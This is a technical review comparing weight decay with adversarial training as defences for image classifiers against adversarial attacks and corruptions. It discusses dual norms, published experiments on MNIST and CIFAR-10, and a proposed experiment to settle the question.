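Weight decay therefore also favours robustness to particular attacks, even though its formula contains no ε. The usual L2 penalty matches L2 attacks. It is the same for a classifier that puts all its weight on one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values as for one with the same L2 norm that spreads its weight evenly over all of them. But the second classifier has an L1 norm about 55 times as large, so an L∞ attack of a given size changes its score about 55 times as much.

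L1 decay has the opposite bias. As the penalty grows, it pushes the classifier to rely on the single input value on which the two classes differ most on average. A classifier that relies on one value has a small L1 norm relative to its L2 norm, but an attacker can fool it by changing that value alone. Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that L1 and L2 decay protect against different types of perturbation. Their later description of weight decay as "less attack-specific" can therefore mean only that its protection varies less between attacks, and experiments must measure how much less.

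### When a penalty is equivalent to an attack

Xu and colleagues proved an exact equivalence for the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) instead of ζ. Their attacker may alter all m training points, but the sizes of the changes must add up to no more than c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, the worst total loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖

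with the attacker's changes measured in the dual of the norm in the penalty. The proof has two steps:

1. Moving a point by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖, so the total can rise by at most c‖w‖.
2. At least one point is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss is a straight line. By spending the whole budget on that point, the attacker raises the total by exactly c‖w‖.

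This attacker has one budget to divide among all the training points, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives each image its own. Dividing the formula by m gives the average loss plus a penalty with λ = c/m. With 10,000 training points and λ = 0.05, the attacker can move every point by 0.05, or move one point by 500 and leave the rest alone. Because the attacker can always move every point by λ, the penalised loss is an upper bound on the adversarial training loss at ε = λ. The bound can be loose, because moving a point by 0.05 doesn't increase its loss if it is far on the correct side of the boundary, but the penalty is the same as if it did.

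If a linear classifier can separate the classes, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the loss under attack, even for the attacker with the shared budget. This case matters for neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied linear regression, which predicts a number, and gave each training point its own budget. The worst squared error for a point is

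(|y − wᵀx| + ε‖w‖_*)² = (y − wᵀx)² + 2ε|y − wᵀx| · ‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*²

For L2 attacks, the last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, the regression form of weight decay. The middle term, which has no counterpart in weight decay, penalises the weights more when the prediction error is larger.

When a model has fewer weights than data points, adversarial training and penalising large weights can give nearly the same answer. In data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, L∞ adversarial training gave almost the same weights as the lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty. The proof that the two are equivalent requires positive outputs, centred inputs and sufficiently small weights. A similar argument links L2 adversarial training to ridge regression.

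When a model has more weights than data points, many choices of weights fit the data exactly. Adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every perturbation size ε up to a certain threshold. Ridge regression approaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm only as the weight decay strength λ goes to zero.

L2 adversarial training and ridge regression differ even on a single data point with an input x of length 1 and an output of 1. Adversarial training gives w = x, an exact fit, for every ε below 1, and w = 0 for every ε above 1. Ridge regression gives w = x/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and never reaches zero. Weak adversarial training and very weak weight decay therefore lead to nearly the same model, but at moderate strengths the two can differ considerably.

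The choice of norm still matters in this setting. For the model that fits the training data exactly with the smallest L2 norm, the upper bound on the extra error from an L∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of features. The error itself may not grow, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite examples in which adding features made such models more vulnerable.

### Which boundary weight decay selects

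Multiplying a classifier's weights w and bias b by the same positive number changes its scores but not its predictions. Shrinking the weights from norm 5 to norm 1 in this way leaves the decision boundary where it was, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. Small weights therefore don't protect a classifier by themselves. Any benefit from weight decay must come from training, where the penalty on large weights may lead to a different boundary.

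The scale of the loss determines how much each training point influences the boundary. If one point is 0.4 from the boundary on the right side and another is 0.4 from it on the wrong side, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is 7.4 times as large for the misclassified point at weight norm 5, but only 1.5 times as large at norm 1. With small weights, bending the boundary around a few difficult points at the expense of the rest therefore does less to reduce the loss.

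*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, an article on Thomas Tanay's website, works out the two extremes. When the norm is very large, only misclassified points contribute to the loss, so training minimises the distance by which they are wrong. When the norm is very small,

ζ(‖w‖₂ · y d(x)) ≈ log 2 − ½‖w‖₂ · y d(x)

and all points count equally. Training then maximises their average signed distance from the boundary, which for two classes of equal size is

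½ · ‖j − i‖₂ · cos θ

Here i and j are the average images of the two classes, and θ is the angle between w and the line joining them. The average distance is greatest when θ is zero, that is, when the boundary is at right angles to this line. If the class averages are 2 apart, the average distance is 1 at θ = 0° and 0.17 at θ = 80°.

A boundary tilts away from this position when the model fits noisy training points. It can tilt towards directions in which the images vary little without misclassifying many other points. An attacker can then reach the boundary with a small change along those directions. The article's tests with SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits showed this pattern. Under strong weight decay, the boundary was perpendicular to the line between the class averages, and it tilted further as the decay weakened. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so the boundary with the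 greatest average distance wasn't the most accurate.

Average distance is also an imperfect measure of robustness. Suppose two points lie 0.1 and 1.9 from one classifier's boundary, and both lie 0.9 from another's. The first classifier has the larger average distance, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool it on one point and can't fool the second classifier on either. Adversarial training at ε = 0.5 raises the loss mainly on points within reach of the attack, whereas strong weight decay doesn't target those points.

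### Extending the account to deep networks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. If a network has l layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all its weights by a positive factor a therefore multiplies its outputs by aˡ:

z(x) → aˡ · z(x)

With a = 0.9, the outputs of a four-layer network shrink to 66% of their original size, and those of a 28-layer network to 5%. The class with the largest output remains the same, but the predicted probabilities become less extreme. As in logistic regression, correctly classified images then have more influence on training.

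Galloway and colleagues extend their account to deep networks, but part of the linear argument no longer holds there. Around each image, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and this gradient differs from image to image. Weight decay limits the gradient's size only indirectly, through the weights of all the layers, and two networks with equally large weights can have very different gradients. Adversarial training with a small L2 budget ε acts more directly on the gradient, because the attack lowers the probability p of the true class by about ε · ‖∇ₓp‖₂.

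The distance to the boundary is also only an estimate when the boundary is curved. Consistent with this, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* reports that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. Weight decay still helped LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks had to change images more to produce confident errors. The attack comparison used one example of each digit and gave no accuracy under attack, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

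### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation breaks the link between small weights and small outputs. For each unit in a layer, it computes

h̃ = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

where h is the unit's value for one image, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value over the current batch. The scale γ and shift β are learned, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the values for three images are 2, 4 and 6, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the weights changes the values to 1, 2 and 3, but the normalised values are still −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Weight decay on this layer therefore can't make the network's outputs smaller.

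Weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights. Halving the weights leaves the layer's output unchanged but doubles the gradient with respect to them. An ordinary gradient step is then twice as large while the weights are half as large, so the relative change is four times as great.

Galloway and colleagues (2019) accept this second mechanism but argue that the loss is still rescaled, though more weakly, because networks usually leave some layers, such as the last one, without batch normalisation. An experiment on a network with batch normalisation is a poor test of the logistic regression account, because weight decay could improve or reduce the network's robustness through the learning rate alone.

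### Digits enlarged to more pixels

The 2019 paper's experiment with enlarged MNIST digits is the most direct test of the linear account. Earlier theory predicted that the damage from an L∞ attack would grow with the square root of the number of pixels. Galloway and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each of four image widths, from 28 to 112 pixels, and attacked each one using FGSM with ε = 0.1.

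At the original size, the classifier had 92.4% accuracy on clean images and 53.9% under attack. The table gives the results at larger sizes as multiples of these figures and of the original loss under attack:

| Image width | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | none | 1.001 | 0.33 | 2.45 |
| 56 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 84 | none | 0.998 | 0.10 | 4.15 |
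| 84 | 0.0225 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 112 | none | 0.992 | 0.1 | 5.96 |
| 112 | 0.05 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

At the largest size, accuracy under attack was about 5% without weight decay and 54% with it. Clean accuracy with weight decay was about 91%. The accuracy ratio of 0.1 has a reported uncertainty of 0.2, but the sixfold rise in the loss leaves little doubt about the effect.

Dual norms help explain the result. The enlargement copied pixels, so each original pixel became 16 identical ones at the largest size. A linear classifier can divide each original weight equally among the 16 copies, which leaves its scores and L1 norm unchanged. FGSM then does exactly as much damage as on the small image, so a larger input doesn't have to make the classifier more vulnerable.

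Without weight decay, training from random weights doesn't find this solution. The weights on identical pixels receive identical gradients, so any differences between their starting values remain throughout training. These differences cancel out on clean images, but they can increase the L1 norm and make FGSM more damaging. Weight decay shrinks them at every step. With λ = 0.05 and the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, 50 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images in batches of 128 would reduce them to less than a ten-thousandth of their original size.

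This probably explains at least part of the recovery, and it limits what the experiment implies about photographs. A larger photograph usually contains new detail instead of exact copies, and training can fit that detail in ways that weight decay doesn't simply erase.

Galloway and colleagues then applied the same values of λ to a ReLU network with two hidden layers, with or without batch normalisation on one of them. They attacked it with 100 small gradient steps under the same L∞ budget. The cells give clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent:

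| Image width | Batch normalisation | No weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | no | 98.2 / 53.2 | 97.6 / 87.9 |
| 56 | yes | 98.2 / 8.6 | 96.2 / 66.2 |
| 84 | no | 98.3 / 47.6 | 97.0 / 87.9 |
| 84 | yes | 98.3 / 6.1 | 93.3 / 65.1 |

Weight decay made a large difference even with batch normalisation. Only one layer was normalised, so this fits the argument about layers without batch normalisation, but the experiment can't separate weight decay's effect on the unnormalised layers from the change in the effective learning rate. Weight decay also reduced clean accuracy more with batch normalisation than without it, by 5 points compared with about 1 point at the larger size.

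The accuracies under attack may be too high. Each step moved a pixel by 0.001, so a pixel could reach the limit of 0.1 only if all 100 steps went in the same direction. The limit was also small, only a tenth of a standard deviation, because the images had been rescaled to unit variance.

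## Experiments that compare weight decay with adversarial training

A 2019 experiment on enlarged images of digits showed that weight decay helped against an attack, but it did not run the same test on an adversarially trained network. Galloway's group had compared weight decay with adversarial training a year earlier, first using a linear classifier on two classes of digit and then using neural networks on CIFAR-10.

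### Threes and sevens

The first test used logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same task to show how badly a linear model can fail. With ordinary training, its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Galloway's group trained one classifier with L2 weight decay, starting from weights they had chosen instead of random ones, and another on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. They then attacked both with FGSM and with a second attack that sets a few chosen pixels to full brightness. Accuracies are in per cent:

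| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | About 20 chosen pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 1 | Robust |
| L2 weight decay | 96 | 41 | Reasonably robust |
| FGSM examples | about 96 | 71 | No better than guessing |

Both defences reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Adversarial training did 30 points better against the attack used in its training, but weight decay did much better against the attack that neither classifier had trained on.

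The dual norms from the previous section explain why changing a few pixels can defeat the FGSM-trained classifier. FGSM training penalises the L1 norm of the weights, but not their concentration on a few pixels. Suppose two classifiers both have an L1 norm of 10, one with its weight spread evenly over all 784 pixels and the other with its weight spread evenly over only 40. FGSM at ε = 0.25 can shift either classifier's score by 2.5. Switching 20 of the pixels a classifier uses from black to white can shift the first classifier's score by about 0.26 and the second's by 5.

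The pixel test is less fair than the FGSM test, though. Galloway's group chose the pixels with the largest positive and negative weights in two classifiers, the FGSM-trained one and one with strong L1 weight decay. The ordinary classifier and the one with L2 decay have their largest weights elsewhere, and the attack did not target those weights. For a linear model, the strongest attack of this kind is easy to compute by ranking the pixels by how much each could lower the score and changing the top 20. Running it separately on each classifier would show how much of L2 decay's advantage remains.

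If the L1-decayed classifier's largest weights make good targets in this attack, that classifier presumably shares the weakness. In that case, the result favours L2 decay over FGSM training but provides little support for weight decay in general.

The results are also hard to generalise because FGSM training had only one main setting. Galloway's group note that changing ε changes how many pixels it takes to reduce the classifier to guessing. A smaller ε might have given a better balance between the two attacks. When they tried ε = 0.5, training failed because no classifier can be both accurate and robust at that budget, though they attributed the failure to the model's limited capacity.

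The chosen starting weights are a smaller concern. The loss of logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single minimum, so the starting point affects the result only if training stops early. In this experiment, FGSM training reached the same solution from any start after enough steps, and adding weight decay of λ = 0.05 did not change that solution.

### The small CIFAR-10 network

For CIFAR-10, Galloway's group built CNN-L2, a four-layer network with 184,800 parameters and no batch normalisation. They compared it with the PGD-trained WideResNet that Mądry and colleagues had released as a public challenge. That network has 32 layers and, by the 2018 paper's figures, about 46 million parameters.

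On L∞ attacks, CNN-L2 was less accurate than the PGD-trained WideResNet at small budgets and more accurate above 40/255. CNN-L2 did better on two attacks that neither network had trained on. The first swaps randomly chosen values within the image, treating red, green and blue separately. With 26% of the values swapped, CNN-L2 classified 63.1% of images correctly, the PGD-trained WideResNet 31.7%, and an ordinary WideResNet 15.4%. The second, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, uses gradients to find the pair of values that most favours a chosen wrong class, sets both to their maximum, and repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit. With a limit of 1% of the values, it succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on CNN-L2 and 28.4% on the PGD-trained WideResNet.

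These results can't be credited to weight decay alone, because the paper says CNN-L2 was also adversarially trained. It was trained for 250 epochs, the last 200 on PGD examples with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the settings used by Mądry and colleagues. The abstract also presents the small model as a combination of the two methods, and the discussion attributes the rough texture of the filters in the version without decay to PGD training. The CIFAR-10 experiments therefore compare adversarial training plus weight decay in a tiny network with adversarial training in a huge one, and include no network trained with weight decay but without adversarial training.

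However, the pixel-swapping results also allow a cleaner comparison, between an ordinary and a PGD-trained WideResNet with the same architecture. PGD training raised accuracy from 15.4% to 31.7%, so adversarial training helped considerably against a disturbance it had not included. Because the swaps are random, they test resistance to a corruption more than to an attack.

### What weight decay added

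Galloway's group also trained the small network in the same way without weight decay. This is the only controlled test of weight decay in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Under PGD attack, the network trained with λ = 0.001 was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate at budgets below 16/255, and the largest difference was 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network trained without decay was more accurate, though accuracy had by then fallen to about 15%.

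Weight decay also helped at every level of pixel swapping, and it helped most when less than 20% or between 40% and 90% of the values were swapped. The headline result was measured at 26%, where weight decay helped less, so much of the 31-point lead over the WideResNet probably comes from the small network's design and not from weight decay.

The lead above 40/255 has even less to do with weight decay, because CNN-L2 was already close to the 10% accuracy of guessing there. Galloway's group also report that almost anything that made the small network fit its data less closely, such as a different optimiser or binary hidden values, made its accuracy decline more gradually and moved the crossover to a smaller budget.

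The attack was weak at those budgets. It started from a random point and took 20 steps of 2 levels each, so it could move a pixel value by at most 40 levels. With a budget of 40/255, a value that starts at the wrong edge of the allowed range can only get back to its level in the original image. At larger budgets, more of the change is noise left over from the random start. An attack whose step size grew with the budget might have reduced both networks to chance accuracy at much smaller budgets.

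The saliency-map results are too close to separate the networks. The group attacked each source image once for every wrong class, so the 100 images gave 900 attempts on each network. Even if those attempts were independent, the difference in success rates would normally vary by about 2 points by chance, and the observed difference is 1.5 points. An earlier run on only ten images gave a difference of 13 points at the same limit, but its success rates were nearly equal (88% on CNN-L2 and 89% on the WideResNet) when the attack could change 5% of the values.

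Galloway's group also tested how confidently the networks classify meaningless images. Starting from random noise, they took one gradient step towards each class in turn. At every step size, the gap between the top two classes was more than twice as large for the WideResNet as for CNN-L2. However, they had trained CNN-L2 with label smoothing, which makes a network's probabilities less extreme on any input. When they took 50 small steps on the two small networks, the version with weight decay was more confident (41% to 81%) than the other (32% to 63%).

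### The 2019 comparison with batch normalisation

In the 2019 paper, the contrast between networks with and without weight decay is much clearer, because no PGD training is involved. Besides its large gains under attack on the enlarged digits, decay improved the ReLU network's accuracy under random noise, which Galloway and colleagues added to the original digits before enlarging them. The noise had the same variance as the images. Accuracies under noise are in per cent:

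| Image width | Batch normalisation | No weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | no | 93.8 | 95.9 |
| 56 | yes | 79.3 | 90.2 |
| 84 | no | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| 84 | yes | 80.5 | 87.7 |

At width 56, weight decay reduced errors under noise by about a third in the plain network and about half in the batch-normalised one. These networks reused the linear classifier's values of λ, and tuning λ for them might have improved the results.

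This is the best evidence that weight decay alone can help against both an attack and a corruption, but it comes from digits and a small attack budget. The budget was a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.03 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is an eighth of the budget in the 3-versus-7 test, where the linear classifier with weight decay got most digits wrong.

The paper's results on photographs do not test weight decay. Its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C experiments compare networks with and without batch normalisation. The attack budget on CIFAR-10 was only about 1.9/255 on the usual pixel scale. On CIFAR-10-C, batch normalisation raised the error rate, averaged over 19 corruptions, by 1.9 percentage points for an 8-layer VGG network, 2.0 points for a 13-layer one, and 1.6 points for a WideResNet.

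Batch normalisation lowered accuracy mostly under noise. Under Gaussian noise, the 13-layer VGG had 64.5% accuracy without batch normalisation and 43.6% with it. Batch normalisation raised accuracy under some other corruptions, such as changes of contrast, where the WideResNet was 4.9 points more accurate with it. These results don't show how a larger λ would affect the same networks.

The small test for excessive invariance also doesn't include an adversarially trained model, although adversarial training is the defence most suspected of causing that error. The test used only 100 digits, and weight decay's 12-point lead over batch normalisation is about twice the variation expected by chance if the two results were independent, so even that comparison is fairly uncertain.

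### Smooth boundaries and larger margins

Later experiments come closer to testing weight decay alone, though none covers both attacks and corruptions. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with one regulariser at a time. Their method penalises the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each class score changes with each input value. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. They also tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

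To see how the networks coped with unfamiliar data, they used USPS, a set of digits from the US postal service with a lower resolution than MNIST. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Regulariser | MNIST | Jacobian norm | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 32.9 | 80.4 |
| L2 weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 99.2 | 4.6 | 83.3 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 81.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 81.3 |

Weight decay had the best result of any single method on USPS, about 3 points above no regularisation, but the Jacobian penalty worked best under random noise. Neither test uses adversarially optimised inputs, and the two rank the methods differently.

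Weight decay also cut the Jacobian norm by a factor of seven on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, from 115.1 to 29.4. Shrinking all the scores also shrinks the Jacobian without moving the decision boundary, so these reductions don't mean that an attacker needed a change four or seven times as large. Hoffman and colleagues plotted slices through the space of images and found that weight decay made ragged boundaries smooth but did not necessarily move them further from the images.

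These attack tests can't isolate the effect of weight decay, because every network used it. The supposedly undefended networks also used dropout, except for a ResNet-18. The adversarially trained networks added FGSM examples with a random perturbation size of at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255. This is much weaker than standard adversarial training, which uses several PGD steps and perturbations of up to 8/255.

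### A range of strengths under black-box attacks

Zimmer and Karame's *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) comes closest to a modern test of weight decay alone. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and varied λ from 0.000001 to 0.01, keeping the other settings fixed. They then attacked 1,000 test images with two black-box methods, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first was a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples against ten substitute networks and then tries them on the target. The second was Square, a random search that queries the target itself, here up to 500 times per image.

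Weight decay had opposite effects on the two attacks. At the usual λ of 0.0005, the transfer attack reduced accuracy to about zero. With almost no decay, accuracy under this attack rose to about 27%, averaged over single networks and ensembles trained on the full dataset. Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that the substitute networks are smooth, and adversarial examples made on them transfer less well to a target with a rougher loss surface. For networks that had each trained on a different part of the data, the same reduction in decay raised accuracy under the transfer attack to 65%, but clean accuracy fell to 77%.

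Stronger weight decay improved accuracy under the Square attack, but only a little for networks trained on the full dataset. Their accuracy stayed between 36% and 42% as the decay strength λ rose from its lowest value to 0.008, 16 times its usual value. Accuracy varied more among networks trained on separate parts of the data, from 32% to 46%.

Calling weight decay "less attack-specific" is misleading here, because the two attacks share a norm and a budget, and whether weight decay helped depended on how the attacker searched. An attacker with white-box access could use either method, or a gradient attack on the network itself, so the resistance to transfer attacks that comes with weak decay does not ensure protection against such an attacker.

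The experiment also shows that ordinary weight decay gives little protection. Many networks that researchers call undefended are already trained with it, including Zimmer and Karame's default network, which had 95% clean accuracy but only 0% under the transfer attack and 26% under Square. Much stronger decay might still do better on photographs, as it did on the enlarged digits, but the nearly flat results up to λ = 0.008 are discouraging. These results don't rule out a benefit from stronger decay in other architectures, because ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which prevents weight decay from shrinking the outputs of most layers.

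Zimmer and Karame then searched for the best combination of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, and compared it with adversarial training. The figures below are for single networks, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Transfer attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary settings | 92 | 8 | 28 |
| Best combination found | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

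At almost the same clean accuracy, adversarial training was 18 points more accurate than the combination of ordinary training settings under the transfer attack and 38 points more accurate under Square, even though the search had chosen that combination by its results on those two attacks. This makes it seem unlikely that ordinary training settings could replace adversarial training against L∞ attacks. The comparison doesn't cover other types of attack, where adversarial training has less of an advantage.

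Other work does not fill this gap. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) and *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) vary weight decay only within adversarial training. For corruptions, *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection* (2021) reports that, among the objectives it compares, an L1 penalty gave the lowest error on CIFAR-100-C and another objective did best on CIFAR-10-C. Neither result is for ordinary L2 weight decay.

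No published experiment seems to have tested L2 weight decay alone, at a range of strengths, against both a strong white-box attack such as AutoAttack and common corruptions. The 2019 claim about "unseen attacks and common corruptions" therefore remains largely untested on photographs.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would vary weight decay and adversarial training independently within one architecture. Six values of λ and six training budgets ε, each including zero, would give 36 combinations. Five random seeds for each would make 180 networks, which is practical for a small CIFAR-10 network. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the optimiser, the number of epochs, data augmentation and label smoothing. Stochastic gradient descent without momentum would be the simplest optimiser to interpret, because an L2 penalty is then identical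 to shrinking the weights directly.

The range of settings tested matters as much as how many are tested. Kireev and colleagues found that the L2 budget that worked best against corruptions was a fifth of the usual one, so testing only the usual budget would put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Weight decay needs an equally wide range, from the usual 0.0005 to values so strong that the network can no longer fit its training data. The 2019 digit experiments used values up to 0.05, a hundred times the usual one.

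The experiments need at least two architectures, one with batch normalisation and one without. If weight decay worked only without batch normalisation, that would support the explanation based on rescaling the loss. Testing a large network without batch normalisation would also show whether the good results of CNN-L2 depended on its size.

To keep the test attacks unseen, the experimenters could choose λ and ε using the eleven spare attacks from the later version of ImageNet-UA, adapted to CIFAR-10, and the four spare corruptions. They could then test the chosen networks on:

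- AutoAttack in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, each at several budgets;
- the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, with a stronger search than ordinary PGD;
- the fifteen main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, at each severity;
- images altered so that people assign them to a different class.

The average over unseen attacks would have to leave out whichever norm the adversarial training used, since an L∞ test is not unseen for a network trained on L∞. The results at each corruption severity are also worth reporting separately, because an average hides differences between them. For example, Kireev and colleagues found that AdvProp did better on mild corruptions because of its higher clean accuracy.

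The attacks also need to work equally well on networks whose outputs differ in scale, because weight decay changes that scale. For example, Hoffman and colleagues tried defensive distillation, which divides a network's scores by a number called the temperature during training. A network trained at a temperature of 100 looked robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it at a temperature of 1, but it was fragile when they attacked it at 100. A loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same positive number avoids this problem. The attacks would also need steps that are large and numerous enough to move each value across the whole budget, which the 2018 attack did not have.

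The most informative comparison would be between networks with the same clean accuracy, as in the 3-versus-7 test. For each method, the experimenters could plot accuracy on the unseen tests against clean accuracy. If the curve for weight decay alone lay above the curve for adversarial training alone, the claim would hold for those tests. They would need separate curves for attacks and corruptions, since one method could do better on attacks and the other on corruptions.

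Calling weight decay less attack-specific would require a higher average accuracy across attacks or a higher worst-case accuracy per image. A small spread between attacks would not be enough, because a network with zero accuracy under every attack has no spread. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, chance variation in the difference between two networks is at most about 0.7 points. The test could therefore detect gains as small as the 3 to 6 points that weight decay added to PGD training in 2018, if the results agreed across random seeds.

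## Hyperparameters and training cost

Two of the advantages that Galloway's group claimed for weight decay in 2019 are practical: it needs no ε, and it does not lengthen training. Weight decay has one main hyperparameter (a setting that the engineer chooses before training), which is its strength λ. The engineer must also choose between an L1 and an L2 penalty, and decide whether to penalise biases and batch-normalisation parameters. Adversarial training needs more decisions:

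| Setting | Common choice on CIFAR-10 | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | L∞, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 0.5 |
| Attack steps K | 7 or 10 | 1, in the fastest methods |
| Step size α | 2/255 | larger, with fewer steps |
| Starting point | random, anywhere within the budget | close to the original image |
| Share of each batch attacked | all of it | any fraction |
| Schedule | full ε from the first epoch | ε rises from zero, or attacks start later |

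The attack budget ε, the number of steps K and the step size α depend on one another. When ε is 8/255, a pixel value at one edge of the L∞ budget is 16 levels from the other edge, so it needs eight steps of 2 levels to cross. Doubling ε without changing K or α leaves much of the budget beyond the reach of the training attacks.

Adversarial training also has the weight decay coefficient, λ, as a hyperparameter. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, by Pang and colleagues, lists the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. All 21 used weight decay, with λ set to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. Their initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and they trained for 30 to 300 epochs.

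### One ε for every image

The objection to a fixed ε is that images differ in how close they lie to other classes. No classifier can be both accurate and robust at two images of different classes if ε is at least half the distance between them, because the image halfway between would need both labels. For example, if the nearest image of another class is 0.3 away from one digit and 0.9 away from a second digit, ε must be below 0.15 for the first and below 0.45 for the second. An ε of 0.25 is therefore too large for the first digit and well below the limit for the second.

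Galloway and colleagues (2018) concluded that ε should depend on each example's distance from the mean of its class and shrink during training. That would require a schedule and a separate ε for each image, so they preferred weight decay, which has a single λ. But distance from the class mean is a poor guide, since an unusual image can be far from its own class's mean without being close to any other class. A single λ also doesn't account for the distances between images. The advantage of weight decay is that it doesn't require a fixed margin around each image, which can be impossible to achieve.

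Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed a separate budget for each image in 2019. A related method, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, stops the attack on an image soon after it fools the network, so images near the decision boundary get smaller changes in training. Pang and colleagues tested three versions of this method on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell by less than 1 point, so testing with PGD alone would have missed much of the loss in robustness.

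This result doesn't refute the objection. AutoAttack perturbed every image by up to 8/255, which disadvantages a method that trains on smaller perturbations for some images. The method also depends on the network's current decision boundary, which may be in the wrong place, rather than on the true distance between classes.

### Is λ easier to tune?

The best evidence that the L2 penalty λ has a wide usable range comes from the linear classifier for 3s and 7s. Galloway and colleagues measured an error rate of 59% under FGSM at ε = 0.25 with λ = 0.05, and 64% with λ = 3.25, which is 65 times as large. The error rate on clean digits was about 4% in both cases. The two runs also started from different weights and trained for different lengths of time.

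Galloway and colleagues increased λ from 0.01 to 0.05 as the digit images got larger, roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. λ therefore had to be adjusted for image size, but the adjustment was roughly predictable. An L∞ budget ε needs no such adjustment here, because enlarging an image by copying each pixel several times doesn't affect the largest change to any pixel.

The best λ also depends on the dataset and the network's design. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the best λ for adversarial training ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.005 across six datasets, a ten-thousandfold difference. For several alternatives to the ReLU, Pang and colleagues had to reduce λ to a tenth of its usual value to avoid much worse results.

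A good λ is also hard to recognise. Pang and colleagues found that clean accuracy hardly changes with λ, with or without adversarial training, so it is a poor guide to which λ gives the most robust network. The engineer has to attack some validation images, which requires choosing a norm and an ε. The choice of attack matters too, since reducing λ helped Zimmer and Karame's networks against transfer attacks but not against Square. An engineer who wants robustness from weight decay therefore still needs ε for tuning, even though the training formula no longer includes it.

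### How sensitive adversarial training is to ε

The effects of a badly chosen ε can be more abrupt. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied ε and the share of each batch that they attacked. They tried 50 combinations on MNIST and 50 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), training each ten times. They then attacked the models with PGD, using an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 17.6% on MNIST and 0.4% on SVHN.

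No combination of ε and the share of images attacked worked well on both datasets. On SVHN, robustness had several peaks and valleys, and on both datasets it dropped sharply when ε and the share were both high. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the drop to networks too small to fit such strong attacks, and note that other researchers had trained a wider network on SVHN with ε = 0.047 and every image attacked. The results may therefore exaggerate how sensitive large networks are to these settings.

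They then searched for the most robust network, with and without a limit on the loss of clean accuracy. These are the best settings that a grid search found in 50 trials, with accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and limit | Training ε | Share attacked | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no limit | 0.49 | 0.86 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, 1.6 points | 0.22 | 0.49 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| SVHN, no limit | 0.049 | 0.48 | 70.9 | 40.0 |
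| SVHN, 14 points | 0.032 | 0.22 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

The two SVHN settings differ by less than 2 points under attack but by almost 15 points on clean images. A search based only on robustness would have selected the network that is much less accurate on clean images. Without a limit, the best training budget was about 1.6 times the test budget on both datasets, so setting ε to the size of the expected attack isn't always best.

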